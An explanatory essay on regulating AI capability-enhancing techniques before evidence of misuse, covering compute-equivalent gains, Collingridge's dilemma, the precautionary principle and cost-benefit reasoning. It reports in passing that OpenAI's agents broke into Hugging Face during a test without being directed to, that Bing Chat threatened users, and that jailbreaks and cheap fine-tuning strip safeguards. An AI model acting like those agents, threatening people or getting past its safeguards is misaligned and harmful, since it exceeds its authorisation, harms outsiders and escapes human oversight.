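# Regulating AI capability-enhancing techniques before evidence of misuse exists

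## What does it mean to regulate a technique before it is misused?

A capability-enhancing technique is a method of building, training or running an AI system that enables it to do more. Examples include letting a language model search the web and having it work through a problem in writing before it answers. Most existing law that touches AI applies instead to targets such as a particular product, what people do with it, or the damage that follows. In 2026 some American lawmakers, and the head of at least one large AI company, proposed legal limits on a technique itself, without citing anyone who had used it to do harm. Such a rule is an early restriction. Whether early restrictions are wise depends a good deal on what the rule restricts and what "misuse" means.

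### Four things a rule can target

In a 2023 chemistry experiment, researchers connected several copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, to a web search, manuals for some laboratory hardware and a liquid-handling robot. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that, given a single request, such as one to synthesise ibuprofen, the system could look up a procedure, write the code for the robot and find mistakes in that code. Legislators who fear that someone will ask such a system to make a nerve agent could regulate any of four things.

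- A rule on the technique would require a licence to connect a language model to laboratory robots. It would cover every model, and it would cover the ibuprofen chemist as much as the poisoner. It would also apply before anyone had made anything.
- A rule on the model would restrict GPT-4: OpenAI would have to test it before release, say, or keep it back. A chemist who connected some other model to the same robot would be free to go on.
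- A rule on the use would forbid anyone to plan the synthesis of a listed poison with AI. The ibuprofen chemist could carry on as before, with any model and any equipment.
- A rule on the harm would punish whoever poisons somebody, with or without AI. Ordinary criminal law already does most of this, but only afterwards.

Some existing rules apply to particular models. In June 2026, the Trump administration put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick (2026) wrote on the news site Techdirt that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

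Legal scholars disagree about what AI regulation should target. Schuett (2019) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that the term "artificial intelligence" is too vague to base a law on, and that legislators should instead name whatever causes the risk. That might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting on the physical world. On his view, a technique can therefore be a legitimate target if its definition is precise, covers neither too much nor too little, and still works as technology changes.

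*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) favors rules that target uses and their effects over rules that target technical features. The same general-purpose model may write children's stories and screen job applicants, and these applications have little in common beyond technical features such as the model's size. Those features are easy to measure but are often poor proxies for the harms people worry about, so rules based on them are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". This argument seems right about model size, but it is weaker when the technical feature is itself the worry, for instance when a design makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

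One reason to regulate techniques rather than capabilities is that a developer knows before training which techniques it intends to use. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper on regulating the most advanced models, points out that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. It therefore makes little sense to impose duties before training on "systems with capability X", because nobody knows yet which systems those will be. The paper lists this among several difficulties in defining what such a law covers.

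### How developers add capability

A language model gets its basic ability from pre-training, the long and expensive main training run in which it learns to predict missing words across an enormous amount of text. Developers measure the size of this run in arithmetic operations, usually called compute. They can then get more out of the model by fine-tuning it, which is a much smaller round of training on selected examples. They can also give it tools, such as a calculator or a browser, or let it reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps (its chain of thought) before it answers. Davidson and colleagues call any technique applied after the main run a post-training enhancement.

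A new architecture is a capability-enhancing technique but not a post-training enhancement, because developers normally change the architecture before the main training run. A model consists of layers of computation, perhaps 100 in a leading model according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, and a developer can change what the layers do or the order in which data passes through them.

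To compare techniques that help with different tasks, Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement into the increase in training compute that would have produced it, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, add the technique, and measure again. They then estimate C′, the compute a model without the technique would need to reach the improved score. The gain is C′/C.

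Toolformer is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests is therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer did not get significantly better at translation, even though it could use a translation system, so the gain there is 1, meaning none. The fine-tuning took about a thousandth as much compute as the original training.

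The table has one example from each of the five kinds of enhancement that Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting: asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
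| Scaffolding: a program that runs the model as an agent | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among answers: a second model rates 100 attempts | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data: fine-tuning on examples of people following instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | about 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The survey dates from 2023 and covers models from that year and earlier. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from other people's published results, so many of the figures are lower bounds and they put little confidence in any single one. When they recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with more recent models, it was smaller.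 The measure also can't be applied to the chemistry robot, because a bare language model cannot run a laboratory experiment at all, so there is no C′ to estimate.

Newer estimates exist, mostly for reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought. OpenAI introduced the first of these in 2024. About a year later, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the gain at roughly 10, with individual estimates from 1 to 100. The extra training probably took less than 20% more compute. Epoch AI calls the numbers highly uncertain because they come from a handful of models and it had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. The improvement was broader than for most earlier enhancements, with only about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI looked at showing essentially none.

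It is also partly out of date to say that post-training takes little compute. Most language models once took 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, but around September 2024 researchers found ways to improve models by using far more compute in post-training.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extends the same measure to architecture and finds that some improvements yield larger gains when developers use more compute. A technique that looks like a twofold gain in a small trial might therefore be worth much more in a full-sized model, and a regulator who had seen only the trial would underrate it.

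### How a model stays under the line

Some laws attach duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), lawmakers want these rules to cover models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or large cyber-attacks, or that could escape control. They use training compute as a stand-in for those abilities.

Suppose the line is at 10²⁵ operations, and a developer trains a model with 4×10²⁴. The model is well under the line. The developer then applies a technique with a gain of 5:

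4×10²⁴ × 5 = 2×10²⁵

On the tasks that the technique helps with, the model now performs like one trained with twice the compute at which the law begins to apply. Its actual training compute has hardly changed. Even if the law counts fine-tuning, and fine-tuning added a full 1%, the total is 4.04×10²⁴. Any technique with a gain above 2.5 would make this model perform like one trained above the legal threshold. Under Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models, it would perform like a model trained with 4×10²⁵, while its actual compute would be at most 4.8×10²⁴. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, there would be no gain.

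This is why some people want rules on techniques as well as on training size. Lowering the threshold to 2×10²⁴ would cover the enhanced model, but also every unenhanced model of the same size that gives no cause for concern.

The example makes the case for technique rules look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, the fivefold gain holds only on certain tests. A model that can use a browser matches a bigger one at looking things up, but may be no better at anything dangerous. Second, much of the change in what a given amount of compute can achieve comes from many improvements at once. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 16 and 60 each year, all methods together. Its author forecasts a factor of about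 20 for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. If the true figure is anywhere near the middle of that range, a fixed compute threshold will quickly become outdated whether or not the law restricts any one technique.

Developers could allow for this in their own safety tests. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a capability level below the one that looks dangerous, to leave room for enhancements not yet invented. Developers may not yet do this adequately in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 25% for how it factors post-training enhancements into its assessments, because the developer promised to account for the uncertainty but did not say how large an allowance it made.

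### What would count as evidence of misuse

Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with an AI system. Fraud and fake sexual images are familiar cases. Misuse of a technique is narrower. It requires that someone deliberately did harm with a system that had the technique, and that the same person would have done less harm, or none, using the same model without it.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Davidson and colleagues mention an AI agent that writes phishing emails as a possible danger of post-training enhancements. If a swindler used such an agent, records might prove that it wrote the emails, but they would not show how well he would have done with an ordinary chatbot. Investigators could try running the same job with the technique switched off. Epoch AI did something similar when it compared the test scores of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking,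 and attributed roughly half of the gain to the longer thinking. A change of architecture usually can't be switched off, so someone would have to train a second model without it, at great expense, to make the comparison. Misuse that depended on a new architecture could therefore happen and never be traced to it, so a lack of recorded misuse is weaker evidence for an architecture than for a browser tool.

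A jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail. It is a signal, meaning an observation short of misuse that a regulator may treat as a reason to act.

Two other kinds of harm need keeping apart from misuse. In an accident, someone uses a system for a decent purpose and it goes wrong: the chemistry robot heats the wrong flask. In the other kind, the system does something that nobody told it to do, and if people cannot stop or correct it they have lost control of it. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is the best-known recent case. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability, and nobody had set them on that company. Many people have argued that closer monitoring of the agents' chains of thought would have let OpenAI step in much sooner, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned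 about it?*

The remedies differ as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. He thinks the danger of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, also named the two as separate risks when he announced a bill on AI in September 2026, as reported in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. So there can be no evidence that a technique has been misused and still be plenty of reason to worry about loss of control. This is at least partly true of both techniques now in dispute.

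### Two live cases

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site *The Information*, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth. This design passes the model's internal numbers through the same layers several times before the model writes anything, which may leave less of its reasoning for people to read. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

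The other case is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Khanna wants to ban it, at least temporarily, where it happens without human input. Amodei instead proposed a speed limit, which might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

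Congress has passed neither proposal. AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could change once Democrats take control of both houses in January. Legislators who take up either technique will have to settle several questions:

- Is there good reason to act before anyone has misused a technique, and what do people lose if the law acts too early?
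- How should regulators choose which techniques to restrict, and what can they go by when there is no misuse to point to?
- Should the law restrict reasoning that humans cannot read, or slow the use of AI to build its successor?
- What happened when governments and scientists restricted techniques early in biology, nuclear technology, weapons and encryption, and how much of that experience applies to AI?
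- How can legislators write an early rule so that they can correct it if it turns out to be wrong?

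## Why act before any misuse has been seen?

Much of the case for early restriction goes back to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which described a "dilemma of control". Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. The damage is now apparent, but cars and the way people use them are difficult to change.

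AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect. If governments act early, they may adopt measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They make no policy recommendations, including on which of these mistakes governments should prefer to risk.

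A dilemma alone gives no reason to act early. Someone who wants to restrict a technique before anyone has misused it has to show that waiting is worse, and the argument for that has four premises:

- Evidence of misuse comes late.
- Some of the harm is permanent.
- A technique becomes harder to withdraw once products depend on it.
- A government can lift an early restriction that turns out to be a mistake.

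Waiting is riskier when evidence of misuse arrives late, when the harm is permanent, and when people come to depend on the technique. Acting early carries less risk if the rule is easy to lift. All four conditions hold for some techniques but are doubtful for others.

### Evidence of misuse comes late

A regulator gets evidence that someone misused a technique only after a developer has put it into a product, somebody has done harm with that product, and investigators have found out. The investigators must also show that the technique made a difference to the harm, which is especially hard for a new architecture.

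Testing models before release only partly makes up for this. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. This was a malfunction, not misuse, but a regulator relying on the test scores would have missed it.

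A clean record may also be weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Its good record helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. If the chance of disaster had been one in ten on every flight, nine safe flights in a row would still have happened about 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

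However, evidence sometimes comes very quickly. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*. The think tank reasonably takes this as evidence that testing before release is not enough, but the episode also shows how much people can learn in a day once a system is public. AI-enabled fraud is also well documented, although Bengio and colleagues note that data on its scale is limited.

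The public first notices what chatbots do in front of it, but a group planning an attack would hide its work. Even public failures don't always lead to an explanation. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on the technical choices behind it, so nobody outside the company could say which technique was to blame.

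The argument that evidence of misuse comes late is most convincing for misuse that is rare, secret and severe. But people could still make this argument after ten years without a single incident, and at some point the lack of incidents has to count against it. Supporters of a restriction should therefore say in advance how long they expect to wait for evidence and what they expect to see by then if they are right.

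### Some of the harm is permanent

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, it cannot recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the Centre for Future Generations estimates that doing so by fine-tuning can cost as little as $200. A company that intends to keep its weights private can still lose control of them, as Meta did with LLaMA. Methods are at least as hard to take back, because engineers who have learned them will still know them after the law changes.

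This might be a reason to restrict the release of weights rather than the technique itself. If a technique runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can usually withdraw it, so the irreversible step is publication. This objection seems right for most techniques, but it fails when one successful misuse would be a disaster. If someone used an AI system to help spread an engineered disease, the outbreak would continue even if the company switched the system off the next morning.

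A more general objection is that governments usually regulate after disasters and often manage well enough. The United States, for example, created its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher (2025) use this example in *Governing AI R&D* and reply that societies can adapt after a plane crash or a financial crisis but may not be able to adapt to a system more intelligent than people. Their reply is about losing control of AI. The equivalent for misuse would be an attack so large that learning from it afterwards would do little to make up for the harm. An AI agent that writes phishing emails doesn't cause harm on that scale, so their argument gives little reason to act before the first victims appear.

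### Products come to depend on the technique

Technologies become harder to change as they grow to depend on one another, because changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling list features that he thought made a technology inflexible, including long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. Competition adds to the problem because rivals work on improving the same design and stop exploring alternatives.

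A small number of AI models now underpin products in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues point out that fixing a problem after deployment disrupts the businesses that use these models. For example, a law against reasoning models would have disrupted no existing product before 2024, but today it would immediately make many coding and research tools worse.

Software is easier to replace than roads, though. Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the export controls of June 2026. A data centre is expensive and takes years to build, but the same chips can run models with or without a given technique. Developers can remove some techniques, such as browser access, in an afternoon. But to remove an architecture, they would have to train a replacement, and if they had built several generations of models on it, they might have no recent alternative to go back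 to. The premise is therefore stronger for recurrent depth than for most tools.

It is also hard to tell when the opportunity to act is running out. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) notes that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". *Social Control of Technological Risks* separates how much people know about a risk from how well they can control it, and puts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage. Many AI techniques fit that description once they are in general use. This is some reason to act while only a few laboratories have a technique, provided somebody can define it.

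### A government can lift an early restriction

One early AI measure lasted only about 15 months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In response to the order, the Commerce Department had proposed that developers report on their models and computing power. But a president can cancel an executive order alone, whereas repealing a statute normally takes both houses of Congress. The reversal also followed a change of president, so it shows little about how well governments drop rules when the evidence turns against them.

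Restrictions can become entrenched just as technologies do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, warned that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds the more serious worry that acting too early can entrench interventions that don't work. Major legislation takes years to pass and may take as long to repeal, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month.

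A ban also prevents people from learning that it was a mistake, because nobody finds out that a technique would have been harmless if nobody uses it. Misuse of a legal technique will eventually leave something to investigate. Companies that have invested in other methods may also be happy for a ban on their competitors' method to continue.

Supporters can reply that lawmakers could give the rule an expiry date and exempt research, so that evidence continues to come in. This is a good reply, but it means the premise is true only of restrictions designed to be lifted.

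Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little damage in the meantime. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate early on how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, or what the pollution itself would cost. People who knew nothing about the future would have no reason to prefer a flexible path to any other. Liebert and Schmidt add that if governments took Collingridge's criteria seriously, the development of new technologies could stop altogether.

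Croy responds that predictions can be more or less reliable. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of petrol ones. Regulators can also partly predict the effects of a new AI technique, because they have some experience with earlier models. But the argument for early restriction then needs an estimate of how likely the harm is.

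### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before they are certain of it. It has weaker and stronger versions, and critics and supporters often have different ones in mind.

The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under this version, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This doesn't require them to act, and somebody still has to compare costs and benefits because the measures have to be cost-effective.

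The strong version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to developers. Nobody may use a new technology until its developers have shown that it will do no harm. They may be unable to show this for a language model, which has more possible uses than anyone can test.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005), the standard criticism of the precautionary principle, that the strong version of the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. A rule against any step that might cause serious harm therefore forbids both approving the drug and refusing it. People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually looking at only one of the two risks. An AI technique that might help one person design a poison and another find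 a treatment raises the same problem.

Sunstein's criticism doesn't apply to the weak version, and he accepts special precautions against catastrophes. It also doesn't defeat the four-premise argument, as long as whoever makes that argument counts the harm the restriction does. A limited form of the strong version is still used in AI policy. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some risk management frameworks require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a new model. This requirement is easier to defend than a demand for proof that a technique will never do harm, because it covers one product and regulators can decide how much evidence is enough.

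### How much evidence should lawmakers demand?

In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. He said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, and several colleagues had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. The same year Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and sixteen co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argues that policymakers should meet a high standard of evidence about the risks if they want to adopt "highly committal policy".

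Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to people like these. They argue that the existing evidence is biased. Technology companies fund or employ many of the researchers who produce it, and the companies disclose what suits them. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Without a legal duty to keep records, companies have a reason not to write down the dangers they notice, because the records could be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues also note that *A Path* had seventeen authors, five of whom did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

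Their other argument is historical. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues mix these quotations with one from the letter to Newsom and invite readers to guess which is which.

The exercise shows that people with something to sell have demanded evidence in order to cause delay, but not that everyone who demands evidence has that motive. Tobacco is also a poor parallel for a technique that nobody has misused, because by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry was denying it. The ozone layer is a better parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

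The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

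Banning a technique is much more like banning an ingredient than requiring a label. By their reasoning, then, a lack of evidence is some reason not to ban recurrent depth, and a reason to make developers tell the government that they use it. Requiring developers to register such designs would have been a better way to find out about Astra's than an anonymously sourced news report.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one. Bengio and colleagues report that several governments, including the US government, have since called for or begun to introduce such measures.

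Bommasani has moved in a similar direction. In 2025, he and a larger group argued in the journal *Science* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. He was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which discusses the evidence dilemma and identifies three sources of better information: public transparency, access for outside researchers, and reports of adverse events.

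Companies may fear that these rules are a first step towards heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that if heavier rules follow, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. A more serious objection is that keeping records doesn't prevent misuse, since incidents are reported only after they happen. If the first misuse of a technique could kill thousands of people, a government that has required only paperwork is in effect waiting for that misuse before it tries to prevent any.

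American lawmakers also face constitutional limits on acting without evidence of misuse. Mark and Scher think a law making AI research secret would count as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which would be very hard to show for a technique with no record of misuse. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a licensing system for releasing models.

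### Restrict or wait: an illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a technique is seriously harmful. If it is, waiting leads to a loss of 100 units that an early restriction would have avoided. The restriction costs 4 units, whether or not the technique is harmful, because people have to do without its benefits. The expected costs are:

Restricting: 4

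Waiting: 0.05 × 100 = 5

Suppose serious harm would mean a loss of 100 units, and restricting a technique would mean a loss of 4. If the chance of serious harm is 5%, the expected loss from waiting is 5 units, so restricting is better by 1 unit. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, and waiting is better. The two choices are equal at 4%.

The 100 units include only losses that an early rule would prevent and a later one would not. If regulators could wait for the first misuse and still prevent half of the damage, the avoidable loss would be 50 and the expected loss from waiting would be 2.5. The result is the same if the early rule prevents only half of the damage because people use the technique anyway. The figure of 100 assumes that evidence arrives late and that the harm is permanent, so anyone who doubts either premise should use a smaller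 number.

If a technique is unlikely to be harmful, products' dependence on it adds little to the expected loss from waiting. Suppose that after a few years, products have come to rely on the technique, so withdrawing it would cause a loss of 10 units instead of 4. The extra loss of 6 occurs only if the technique turns out to be harmful, which has a probability of 0.05, so it adds 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 to the expected loss. Dependence becomes important if it would prevent the government from acting at all.

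The calculation so far assumes that the government lifts the restriction once it is no longer needed. Say that the 4 units pay for two years, after which everyone knows whether the technique is harmful. There is a 95% chance that it isn't and that the restriction should go. Suppose there is an even chance that it nevertheless stays for two more years and costs another 4 units:

4 + (0.95 × 0.5 × 4) = 5.9

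Waiting, at 5, is now the better choice. A 27% chance of an unnecessary extension is enough to make it so. If the restriction would stay for ten more years, at a loss of 20, a chance of about 5% would be enough.

| What is assumed | Restricting costs | Waiting costs | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of serious harm | 4 | 5 | restrict |
| 2% chance | 4 | 2 | wait |
| 5% chance, avoidable loss of 50 | 4 | 2.5 | wait |
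| 5% chance, even odds of two unnecessary extra years | 5.9 | 5 | wait |

The 5% is a guess, and the arithmetic makes it look more solid than it is. Casper and colleagues quote two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject estimating the probability of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions. A narrower estimate about one technique may be easier to defend, but it's hard to believe anyone could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 3% one, and in this example the decision depends on that difference.

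An average can also hide disagreement. Suppose half of the government's advisers put the chance at 1% and the other half at 9%. The average is 5%, so the calculation comes out the same as if they all agreed, but finding out who is right would be worth a lot. If regulators could learn for certain, before deciding, whether the technique was harmful, they would restrict it only in the 5% of cases where it was. The expected loss would fall from 4 units to 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The answer would therefore be worth 3.8 units, almost the whole loss from restricting the technique. No real test is that good, and the answer has to come before the misuse, but this is a strong argument for the process rules that Casper and colleagues want.

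The size of the loss is also uncertain. In a 2024 article on unpredictable, high-impact harms from AI, Kolt argues that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to the worst outcomes, partly because people tend to overlook unlikely disasters. A regulator who gave the 100-unit loss double weight would restrict the technique at any chance above 2%. Extra weight seems reasonable for a loss society could not recover from, but it is easy to abuse. If an advocate imagines a loss of 100,000 units, a chance of one in 25,000 is enough to justify losing 4 units to a restriction, and nobody can show that the chance is smaller.

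## What is lost when a technique is restricted too early?

An early restriction blocks a technique's benefits from the day it takes effect, whether or not anyone would ever have misused the technique. People who favor waiting for evidence of misuse argue that these benefits include many of the tools that protect society from misuse. They also doubt that a restriction prevents much harm, because developers and criminals can often get the same result another way.

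### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be able to build new things without first asking for approval. In the institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he calls the alternative the "mother, may I" approach. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) proposed that Congress hold off such regulation for a time.

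The R Street Institute compares allowing a technique until there is evidence of misuse to the presumption of innocence, though it accepts that AI will need some safeguards. Courts can accept that some guilty people go free because one person can usually do only limited harm. The comparison therefore seems roughly right for a technique that helps scammers write better emails, but not for one whose first misuse could be a disaster.

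In 2024, the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) commented on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, on misuse of "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. ICLE objected that almost any tool has harmful uses, so the label is a poor guide to what needs regulating. It wants regulators to act on harms they can demonstrate, and courts to hold liable whoever could have prevented a harm most cheaply. For the chemistry robot, that might be the laboratory that owns it rather than OpenAI. This works well if there is somebody to sue and money can make up for the harm, but both conditions may fail after a very large attack.

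Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a better answer for large attacks, because they propose something to do in the meantime. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) advises governments to build resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Against hackers, this means paying people to find and report software flaws, and helping hospitals and power companies test their own systems. Against engineered diseases, it means screening orders for synthetic biological material and tracking dangerous supplies. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

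Restricting the technology instead relies on keeping it out of the wrong hands, which Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation. They expect this to fail for AI because its core techniques are widely known and it has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. If someone leaked a powerful model or found a much cheaper way to train one, a society that had relied on nonproliferation would have few other defences. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so nonproliferation can delay the spread of new capabilities by only a few months.

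The gap may be wider for some dangerous abilities. In July 2026, The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* put Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, well behind the best Western models on tests of hacking ability. But the main weakness of resilience is that governments haven't built much of it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit this and partly blame how hard it has become to get anything through the federal government. If legislators reject a restriction because resilience is better but then don't fund resilience, people will have neither protection.

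Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out restrictions altogether. They ask for a stronger justification the more of these features a measure has:

- It responds to harm that people expect, not harm that has occurred.
- It burdens people who did not cause the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

If Congress passed a law against recurrent depth in the usual way, it would have the first two features but not the third. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models came closer to having all three.

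### Lost benefits, including defences

Security researchers have used automated tools for years to find flaws in software at a scale no human could match. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to see what makes it fail. Anyone can download these tools, including criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. If governments had restricted fuzzers as soon as someone saw that hackers could use them, many of the flaws they helped find might still be there.

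In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, to defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke in, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). A ban on Chinese models would have denied Hugging Face that tool, although it might have managed with another.

A restriction can also affect far more people than regulators intended. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

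Safety research may suffer as well. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees have the deep access that much of this research requires. A ban on recurrent depth without a research exemption would stop researchers from finding out whether people can learn to read the reasoning of a recurrent-depth model, because they need such a model to study.

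A ban on one technique would lose only what that technique does better than the next-best method, which might be a great deal or almost nothing. Estimates of generative AI's total value are therefore not much help in judging the loss. For example, ICLE cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy.

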